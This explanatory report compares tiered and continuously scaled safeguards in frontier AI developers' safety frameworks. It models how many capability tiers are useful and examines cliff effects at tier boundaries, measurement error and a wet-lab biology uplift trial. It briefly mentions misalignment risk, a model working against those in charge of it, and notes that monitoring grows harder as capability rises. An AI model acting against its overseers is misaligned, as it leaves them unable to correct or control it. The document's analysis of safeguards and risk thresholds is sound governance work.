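# Tiered and continuously scaled safeguards for AI models

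## How capability tiers decide which safeguards an AI model gets

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, protect some more heavily than others. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as filtering its answers, monitoring what customers do with it, limiting who may use it, or protecting its weights against theft. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters. Safeguards also have drawbacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, and filters block some legitimate questions. Developers therefore try to match the strength of protection to the danger of the model. Most do this with tiers, which are bands of capability or risk within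 which every model must have the same safeguards.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Sixteen companies committed to publishing one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve published policies, nine of which have capability thresholds. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds.

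### The four pieces of a tier system

A tier system has four parts: a measure of capability, a threshold on that measure, a set of safeguards required at the threshold, and someone who decides whether a model has crossed it. For example, suppose a developer has just finished training a model called Larch and worries that it might help people make biological weapons.

The developer first has to measure that ability. Testing it directly would mean letting someone build a weapon, so the developer uses indirect tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. Suppose Larch's developer runs similar tests and finds that beginners with Larch get 60 percent of a written laboratory plan right, compared with 35 percent for beginners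 with a search engine. Those figures depend on how thoroughly the testers try to bring out the model's abilities. Models tend to do better when they reason step by step, or when the tester keeps the best of several attempts. Anthropic (2026) concedes in the public history of its policy that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques like these.

To judge whether a model's test score is dangerous, developers need a capability threshold, the level of ability that counts as dangerous. They usually define it in words. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI similarly sets its threshold at meaningful help, compared with the tools available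 in 2021, for a novice who wants to create a known threat. A few developers, including xAI and Magic, rely much more on benchmark scores.

A threshold written in words can describe the danger people fear, but it doesn't settle whether Larch's 25 extra points amount to significant help. A numerical threshold would settle that, but the number may be wrong. Anthropic has tried both. Under its 2023 policy, a model set off the trigger for dangerous autonomy if it passed at least half of a list of tasks. In October 2024, the company replaced prespecified tests with a reasoned case that the model is still far enough from the threshold, arguing that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious.

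Suppose the developer concludes that Larch is over the threshold. It must then add several safeguards at once: filters that screen conversations about pathogens, an exemption procedure for vetted biologists, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and tighter control over the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic's safeguards for this threshold are roughly the same. None of these additions would be required if Larch were below the threshold. Because the developer drew up the list before it had Larch's results, nobody has to argue for each item separately while a finished product waits for release.

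Someone has to declare that Larch has crossed the threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on the risk assessment and what follows from it. They share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

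A disagreement in 2026 illustrates how much room this leaves for interpretation. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, and the gains from those years multiply. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, the effective gain is a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, a year would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

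In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which had seen the unredacted report, derived a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold already, although the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed". On 10 November, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it now considered the threshold met, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In a report dated one day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.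 Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the report concerns a single model and the statement to the regulator concerns the direction of the company's research. But to tell whether the stronger measures were due, an outsider would have needed to know whose judgement counted and on what date.

### Where the AI Safety Levels came from

In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the four biosafety levels for laboratories that handle microbes. At biosafety level 1, students can grow harmless bacteria on an open bench. At biosafety level 4, used for Ebola, staff work in sealed suits with their own air supply or behind equally tight barriers.

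ASL-1 was for systems with no real potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but offered little that a search engine would not. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks allow, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but expected it to involve a further large increase in both the potential for misuse and autonomy. It promised to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below, but withdrew that commitment in March 2025.

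In that first version, "ASL-3" could mean either a kind of model or a set of precautions. In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two, as biologists do with risk groups for microbes and biosafety levels for laboratories. An ASL became a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined which set a model needed. All of Anthropic's models were under ASL-2 at the time. A model that could help someone with basic training build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would need ASL-3, and one that could do complex AI research independently might need ASL-4 or higher. Limited autonomy, one of the original routes to ASL-3, became a "checkpoint". When a model reaches it, Anthropic does more testing and speeds up its work on stronger safeguards, but doesn't automatically raise the model's ASL.

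Under its current policy, Anthropic now uses the levels only for protections it already maintains. For future abilities, it has come to consider a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and instead asks what a developer should be able to argue about the risk from its systems.

### The other two frameworks, and where all three stand

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, which the company applies separately to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards ready before release. A model reaches Critical if it could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must then also be in place during development.

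Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, is based on Critical Capability Levels. For each main route to severe harm, the level is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. The levels cover misuse, the automation of machine-learning research, and misalignment, the danger of a model working against the intentions of the people in charge of it.

By the end of 2026 all three companies had changed their frameworks or promised to. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and no newer version seems to have replaced it. On 30 November the company added a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its framework, Constantin reported, but no new text appears to have followed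 by late November. The April 2025 thresholds were therefore still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes newer procedures, including safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before it reaches the public. Google DeepMind dates version 3.1 of its framework to 17 April. The company has since added "tracked" tiers below its red lines for weapons of mass destruction and for misalignment, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. The contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026),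 from October, list separate assessments against the critical levels and against a second set, abbreviated TCL, presumably the tracked ones.

### The staircase and the slope

With tiered safeguards, a developer protects every model in a tier equally strongly and adds protection only when a model's abilities become dangerous enough to cross the threshold into the next tier. With continuous safeguards, the developer adds a little protection for every small increase in dangerous capability.

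Let *c* be capability and *s* the strength of protection. A tiered rule has thresholds *t*₁ < *t*₂ < … < *t*ₙ and strengths *s*₀ < *s*₁ < … < *s*ₙ. A model below *t*₁ gets *s*₀, a model from *t*₁ up to *t*₂ gets *s*₁, and so on, with *s*ₙ for models at *t*ₙ or above. Within a tier, *s* stays constant as *c* changes. A continuous rule is a function *s* = *f*(*c*) that rises with *c* and has no jumps, so a small enough change in capability produces only a small change in protection.

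A hypothetical model, Larch, scores 58 on a capability scale from 0 to 100, then 62 after another month of training. The simplest continuous rule sets safeguard strength equal to capability (*s* = *c*), so Larch's protection rises from 58 to 62. A tiered system with thresholds at 30, 60 and 90 could instead give each tier the strength that the continuous rule reaches at that tier's upper end. Larch's protection would then rise from 60 to 90 over the same month.

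In practice, neither axis is a simple scale. "Strength" covers both a filter and a locked server room, which stop different people from doing different things. One way to measure it is by which attackers the safeguards should defeat. RAND, an American research institute, does this for model weights with five security levels. Anthropic suggests roughly the fourth level as an industry standard once AI can stand in for the scarce experts a team would need to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. The horizontal axis has a similar problem, because danger depends on more than capability. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems also depends on how heavily people rely on a system and what sensitive assets it can reach. The natural horizontal axis for a slope is therefore estimated risk, with capability as a large part of it.

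Tiered and continuously scaled safeguards can also rest on the same principle. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it described the principle behind its levels as "proportional protection", meaning safeguards that scale with potential risk. Taken literally, that describes continuous scaling. The levels approximate it with a few fixed sets of measures that a company can design, build and test ahead of time.

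How closely the staircase matches the slope depends on where the steps are set. The staircase in the example above overprotects some models: Larch, at 62, gets 28 points more protection than the slope would give it. If each tier instead took the slope's strength at its lower end, a model at 89 would get only 60, which is 29 too few. Setting the tier from 60 to 90 at 75 keeps the error to 15 points or less, but if models are spread evenly across the tier, half of them get less protection than they should. A developer can also use smaller steps. Anthropic has raised that possibility for its automated-research threshold, saying it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that require less demanding versions of the same measures.

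## How many tiers are useful

More tiers let a developer match protection to danger more closely. But each tier needs its own set of safeguards, and the developer has to be able to tell which tier a model belongs in. A simple mathematical model shows this tradeoff.

### What each extra tier gains

Suppose that a model's capability, *x*, ranges from 0 to 1, that models are spread evenly over this range, and that the ideal strength of protection equals *x*. If the developer gives a model protection *a* instead, the loss from the mismatch is *k*(*a* − *x*)², where *k* expresses how much mismatches matter. Too much protection counts as a loss, as does too little, and doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

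A developer with one standard for every model does best to set it at 0.5. Across an interval of width *w*, the squared distance from the midpoint averages *w*²/12, so the average loss is *k*/12. Now suppose the developer cuts the scale into *n* equal tiers and gives each one the protection that suits its midpoint. Each tier has a width of 1/*n*, and the average loss falls to

*k* / (12*n*²).

Two tiers reduce the loss by 75 percent, from *k*/12 to *k*/48. Three tiers reduce it by 89 percent, four by 94 percent and ten by 99 percent. Going from four tiers to ten therefore gains only about five percentage points.

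Economists have found the same pattern in other problems. Robert Wilson's *Efficient and Competitive Rationing* (1989) considers customers who place different values on a scarce supply, such as electricity during a shortage. Ideally, the supplier would serve customers in order of how much they value the supply. Wilson showed that if the supplier sorts them into *n* priority classes instead, the loss compared with a full ranking shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*², so a few classes capture most of the benefit. Preston McAfee's *Coarse Matching* (2002) extends the idea to pairing, for example, workers with jobs. Sorting each side into a high and a low class, and pairing at random within the classes, achieves at least half of the gain from perfect sorting for a wide range of distributions. If the values on both sides are spread evenly along a scale and a pair produces the product of its two values,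 the share is 75 percent, the same as with two tiers of safeguards.

Setting safeguards for the midpoint of each tier leaves half of the models underprotected, so a developer may instead set them for the most capable model in the tier. The gap then runs from zero at the top of the tier to 1/*n* at the bottom, and the average loss is *k*/(3*n*²), four times as much as with midpoints. The developer would need twice as many tiers to bring the loss back to the midpoint level. But all of the loss now comes from overprotection, which a developer worried about biological weapons may well prefer to underprotection.

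A tier's standard can also be set between its midpoint and its top. If underprotection is *m* times as bad as overprotection of the same size, the best standard is a fraction √*m*/(1 + √*m*) of the way from the bottom of the tier to the top. For *m* = 9, that is three quarters. On the scale from 0 to 100 used for Larch, the tier from 60 to 90 would then get protection of 82.5, compared with 75 at the midpoint.

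### What each extra tier costs

So far, more tiers are always better, but this no longer holds when each tier takes work to set up. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every threshold has a threat model, which describes how the ability could lead to severe harm, and automated tests that show when a model may have reached the threshold. OpenAI may also check those tests with slower studies, such as laboratory trials run by outsiders. It then has to show that the safeguards for that level work. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse many from earlier releases, but this saves work only if several models share a tier.

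If each tier has a fixed cost *F*, the total cost of *n* tiers is *k*/(12*n*²) + *nF*, which is lowest when *n* is the cube root of *k*/(6*F*). For example, if *k* is 384 times *F*, then *k*/(6*F*) is 64 and the best number of tiers is four.

| Tiers | Share of the single-standard loss removed | Total cost when *k* = 384*F* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33.0*F* |
| 2 | 75% | 10.0*F* |
| 3 | 89% | 6.6*F* |
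| 4 | 94% | 6.0*F* |
| 5 | 96% | 6.3*F* |
| 10 | 99% | 10.3*F* |

Nobody knows the true ratio of *k* to *F*, but the best number of tiers grows only with its cube root, so the answer is fairly insensitive to it. The ratio would have to rise eightfold for the best number to double from four to eight. The table also shows that having one tier too many is much better than having only one tier. If each tier has to protect against its most capable member, the best number for the same figures is six.

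These results assume that the loss grows with the square of the gap and that models are spread evenly along the scale. If the loss grew in proportion to the gap instead, two tiers would remove only half of it and four would remove 75 percent. Squaring makes sense if small mismatches hardly matter, but a filter that is slightly too weak might fail completely against a determined attacker. Real models also aren't spread evenly. If a developer's next ten models all score between 0.7 and 0.9, four equal tiers will divide them into only two groups, split at 0.75.

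Danger is also a single number in the model, whereas many organisations rate hazards on a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability on one side and bands of severity on the other. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and can even rate the smaller risk higher.

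A matrix with few tiers can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, a matrix might divide both probability and severity into thirds. A hazard with a probability of 0.32 and a severity of 0.65 would then rate low on probability and medium on severity. A second hazard with 0.34 on both would rate medium on both, so it would get the higher overall rating. But if risk is probability times severity, the first hazard has a risk of about 0.21 and the second about 0.12.

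Tiers of a single ability can't reverse the order like this if the developer measures the ability accurately, because a model in a higher tier is always more capable than one in a lower tier. But combining several rough ratings, such as ratings of what a model can do and how many sensitive systems it can reach, can still reverse the order.

### How measurement error limits the number of tiers

A developer never observes *x* directly. It gets a test result that misses *x* by some amount. Suppose the errors average out to zero and have a standard deviation of σ, which measures their typical size. Even a perfectly continuous rule would then match protection to the test result and not to the true capability, at an average loss of *k*σ². Tiers add a rounding loss on top. Ignoring the ends of the scale, the total is

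*k*(σ² + 1/(12*n*²)).

The rounding adds less than the error itself once the number of tiers, *n*, exceeds 1/(σ√12), or about 0.29/σ. If σ is a tenth of the scale, this threshold is 2.9, so three tiers are enough. The error then contributes 0.0100*k* and the rounding 0.0093*k*, for a total of 0.0193*k*. A fourth tier would reduce the total to 0.0152*k*, but no number of tiers could bring it below 0.0100*k*. Halving σ with better tests would help more than adding a fourth tier. It would bring the total for three tiers down to 0.0118*k*, about the same as using seven tiers with the original σ.

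Finer tiers also put more models in the wrong tier. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of a tenth of the scale, about 8 percent of models are misplaced with two tiers, 24 percent with four, and 57 percent with ten. Each mistake is less serious when the tiers are narrower, but a company and its critics can still argue about it.

In practice, the errors probably don't average out to zero. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. If tests understate capability by an average of *b*, that adds *kb*² to the loss, however many tiers there are. An average shortfall of 0.1 would add as much to the loss as all the random error in the example above. A developer can correct for this only by adjusting its estimate upwards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance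 Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, says that OpenAI has sometimes made a cruder correction, treating models as past a threshold because it could not rule out that they had reached it.

It can take weeks to decide which tier a model belongs in, even when there are only two thresholds. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentioned preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations. If there had been several more thresholds nearby, the company would have had to decide whether Astra met each of them.

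Errors are likely to be larger still when several companies share one scale. In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed common thresholds based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts how a text continues, together with other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published values for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. A shared standard would therefore support fewer tiers than a single company could use, unless the companies agreed on a better way to measure.

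### If risk rises in jumps

The model assumes that the need for protection rises evenly with capability. Suppose instead that every AI model with capability up to 0.5 needs protection of 0.2 and every model above that needs 0.8. Two tiers with a boundary at 0.5 would then give each model exactly the protection it needs, and more tiers would not help. Three equal tiers would do worse, because the need jumps in the middle of the second tier. The best standard for that tier is 0.5, which misses by 0.3 for a third of all models and causes an average loss of 0.03*k*.

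With a jump like this, the position of a boundary matters more than the number of boundaries. If the developer puts its only boundary at 0.6, a tenth of all models get 0.6 less protection than they need, and the average loss is 0.036*k*.

OpenAI's definitions suggest that it expects the danger to jump at its upper threshold, since High concerns existing routes to severe harm and Critical concerns new ones. In biology, a model can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the worst agents on the US government's list. OpenAI says society would have few safeguards against such an agent. The danger plausibly does rise abruptly there, since vaccines and treatments for known diseases may not work against a new one.

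For automated AI research, a jump is harder to see. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is to produce a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep that up for several months. Anthropic's threshold uses a doubling of the overall pace. But a model that makes progress 4.9 times as fast is hardly safer than one that makes it 5 times as fast. Both companies seem to have picked a point on a slope. (OpenAI's threshold also has a second route, a superhuman AI research scientist, which sounds more like a change in kind.)

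A smooth improvement in ability can also raise risk so steeply that it looks like a jump. Suppose an attack needs ten steps in a row to succeed, and a model has the same probability of getting each one right. If that probability is 80 percent, the whole attack works 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent it works 35 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, 60 percent. Much of the increase in risk happens over a short stretch of the capability scale. A developer who knew where that stretch was would put several narrow tiers there and wide ones on either side.

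The developer has to choose its boundaries before it has seen such a model. One way around this is to set an early boundary that triggers only more testing, as Anthropic's checkpoint for limited autonomy did. This avoids most of the setup work that a new tier requires, and it gives the developer more measurements in the range where it may later need a full tier.

### How many levels developers use

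The tiers in a real framework are easy to miscount. Two thresholds create three tiers, because models below the lower threshold form their own tier. Some named levels also make no difference to the safeguards.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had four risk levels called Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI could release a model if its risk after safeguards was Low or Medium, but not if it was still High, and it could not continue developing a model whose risk was still Critical. Low and Medium had the same rule, so the four levels amounted to three tiers. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" because those levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. It kept High and Critical as thresholds, so there were still three tiers.

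In the loss model, removing a boundary that changes no safeguards does not increase the loss. But the old four levels also let outsiders see that a model had moved from Low to Medium, and ask what would take the next model to High. With two thresholds, a model far below High gets the same label as one just short of it. OpenAI could restore that information by publishing a finer rating that does not affect safeguards.

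OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over AI. In cybersecurity and biology, tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the wording of High and Critical, and tier 1 covers less capable models. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, but sets out no tiers for it. OpenAI is still at an early stage of working out how to assess that risk, and thinks that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. The loss model supports this view. If σ is around 0.29, measurement error alone produces a loss of *k*/12, the same as giving every model the same protection, so splitting models into tiers using such a poor test would achieve little.

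The Frontier Governance Framework runs alongside the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates to 2023, because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined there, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new version did not appear to be out by 1 December, so its number of levels isn't known. Astra has reached Critical, the highest level in the current version, in cybersecurity, so the framework has no further level to separate Astra from a much more capable model.

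In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for shared safety standards. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before their models passed each set capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability increases. The proposal doesn't specify how many thresholds there should be.

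Google DeepMind's new Tracked Capability Levels let the company label models that are worrying but not yet critical. OpenAI lost this kind of information when it dropped its Medium tier. The safeguards that come with a tracked level determine whether it also reduces the mismatch between protection and danger.

Anthropic split chemical and biological weapons into two thresholds, one for known weapons and one for novel ones, much as OpenAI distinguishes High from Critical, but it merged its two thresholds for AI research into one. These changes make some sense if the danger from weapons jumps when novel agents come within reach, while the danger from automated research rises gradually. But the single research threshold leaves a very wide tier below it. A model that speeds up Anthropic's research by a factor of 1.1 now falls in the same tier as one that speeds it up by a factor of 1.97, METR's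 figure from August 2026. If the need for protection rises steadily over that range, then under the loss model at least one boundary in between would be better, such as one of the earlier, less demanding thresholds that Anthropic has said it may add.

### What experts think

The most direct evidence of expert opinion comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper by Schuett, Choi and colleagues that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in August 2025. They invited 379 experts, 268 from a network run by the OECD and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 of them took part, rating 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). All the questions were optional, and between 114 and 120 people answered those about the number of thresholds.

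The experts supported several tiers of capability thresholds (average rating 0.90) and different thresholds for different types of capability (1.06). They were less sure about risk thresholds, which refer directly to the probability and severity of harm.

| Statement about risk thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| There should be a single threshold, for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| There should be two tiers, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risk | 0.02 |
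| There should be more than two tiers | 0.50 |

The combined statement's rating of 0.02 is odd, because the same experts supported both of its thresholds when they rated them separately, giving 1.25 to a threshold above which risk is unacceptable and 0.91 to one below which it needs no further reduction. Perhaps some of them read the combined statement as a proposal for exactly two tiers, and wanted more. Others may have had no firm view. About a quarter of participants neither agreed nor disagreed with having more than two tiers, and another 9 percent answered "I don't know". Several commented that the best number depends on the circumstances.

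The survey therefore gives some support to having more than one threshold, but it doesn't show whether a developer should have three tiers or six. Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. They didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have made thresholds seem more desirable. They also defined a capability threshold as a combination of dangerous abilities and adequate safeguards, which some participants may have understood differently. The answers date from 2024, before OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made most of the changes described above.

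The experts were more confident about the obstacles. They agreed, with an average score of 1.21, that the limitations of current tests make it hard to set and apply capability thresholds. Participants from private companies agreed less strongly, averaging 0.67 compared with 1.46 for the others. The experts also agreed, with an average of 1.13, that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability. This is a practical argument against having many tiers, because a developer who can't say how the protection needed at a capability score of 0.6 differs from that needed at 0.7 has no basis for using different safeguards.

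## What happens at the boundary between two tiers

At a tier boundary, a very small change in a model's capability, or in the developer's measurement of it, causes a large change in cost or protection. This cliff effect occurs, for example, when a month of training raises the hypothetical model Larch's score from 58 to 62, past a threshold at 60.

Suppose the harm a model could do without safeguards is proportional to its score. The safeguards in the tier from 30 to 60 prevent half of that harm, and those in the tier from 60 to 90 prevent 95 percent. The residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place, is 15 for a model at 30 and rises to almost 30 for a model just below 60. It drops to 3 at 60 and is still only about 4.5 at 89. Over the month, Larch's residual risk falls from 29 to 3.1, although Larch has become slightly more dangerous.

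The riskiest model a company offers may therefore be the one just below the line rather than its most capable one. If the company sells models at 59 and 61, customers can also choose between them, and someone who wants help with a weapon will prefer the model at 59, which is almost as useful and much less closely guarded.

A line between tiers is justified if danger jumps there, because weaker safeguards are then good enough below it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, defines a capability threshold as a level at which risk would rise meaningfully if the safeguards stayed the same. If danger instead rises smoothly, a company that wouldn't release a model just above the threshold without stronger filters has little reason to be comfortable with one just below it. Under the policy, when a model is "just barely below" the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer may allow less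 further training than usual until the stronger safeguards are ready. This keeps the model from crossing the threshold, but it doesn't add any protection at the model's current level.

Anthropic released a pair of models on either side of a tier boundary, with Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 (*System Card*, 2025). Opus 4 did much better on tasks about acquiring a virus and worried expert testers more, while Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly on its predecessor. Nine months later, in its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still named Sonnet 4 as the most capable model with only ASL-2 protections, and described it as noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry than Opus 4.6, its best model at the time. Anthropic rated the overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Sonnet 4 is the model to check first when judging whether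 ASL-2 is enough, since any weaker model in that tier should pose less risk.

### The jump in protection and the jump in cost

Protection and cost both jump at the boundary, but not necessarily by the same amount. The jump in protection matters to everyone a model could harm, while the developer and its customers bear the added cost. That cost gives the developer a reason to prefer a score just below the boundary, such as 59.

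The ASL-3 safeguards gave Opus 4 only narrow protection. Anthropic sent the model tens of thousands of requests that clearly broke the company's rules, on subjects from ransomware to violent threats. The safeguards made almost no difference overall. Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43 percent of the requests without them and 98.76 percent with them, while Sonnet 4, which didn't have the safeguards, scored 98.99 percent. But when Anthropic reran the biology requests with the safeguards on, they blocked every harmful response. These were simple one-message requests, so the result doesn't show how well the safeguards would hold up against an expert who kept trying.

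Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to require about 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or something close to it. The company says in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that its filters need a "moderate" amount of extra computing and will inevitably block some legitimate requests. A developer mostly designs and builds such safeguards once, for the first model that needs them. The next model to cross the threshold mainly adds more computing and blocked requests, while the gain in protection can be as large as before.

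A developer can also build the next tier's safeguards before any model crosses the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold for ASL-2 safeguards to suffice, but it had improved on some of the weapons-related tests. After releasing it, Anthropic decided to build the ASL-3 safeguards for its next top model whether or not that model turned out to need them. It wanted them ready in time and wanted to start finding their faults early. This left less to build later, and the new safeguards still added the same protection.

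A developer's safeguards may provide less protection, with no less burden on the developer, when a rival sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because attackers can switch to that model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider rivals' weaker safeguards when judging whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. This reasoning is sound for any single company, but if every company relies on it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

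### Why the line is hard to find

In February 2026, Anthropic said its preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it. It called this the "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as the example. Its models now pass most of the quick, easy biology tests, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but the results aren't strong evidence that it is high either.

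Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability takes different evidence from showing that it has one. A model that fails easy questions about viruses is unlikely to guide anyone through making one. Correct answers show that the model has the knowledge, but making a virus also takes steady hands, working equipment and the ability to notice when an experiment has gone wrong. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew at the time how much that would help a beginner in a laboratory.

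Somewhat more realistic tests can still be quick. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial Anthropic ran for the Claude 4 models, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The trial measured how much the model helped with planning, but participants didn't have to carry out their plans.

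### The laboratory trial

To get better evidence, Anthropic supported "an extensive wet-lab trial", in which people handle real biological materials. Anthropic didn't name the trial, but this was probably the one that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The funders listed in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which Anthropic exchanges views with other AI developers.

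Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received safety training but no scientific instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

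Three of the five tasks formed the core of a procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The main question was how many people would complete all three. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids precisely (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
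| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

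So few people finished that the trial couldn't measure the main effect well. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Outside forecasters, comprising 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, had predicted 12 and 27 percent (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). At the success rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 1,500 people in each group, roughly twenty times as many as this one had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 percent to about 9.4 percent, a factor of 1.42.

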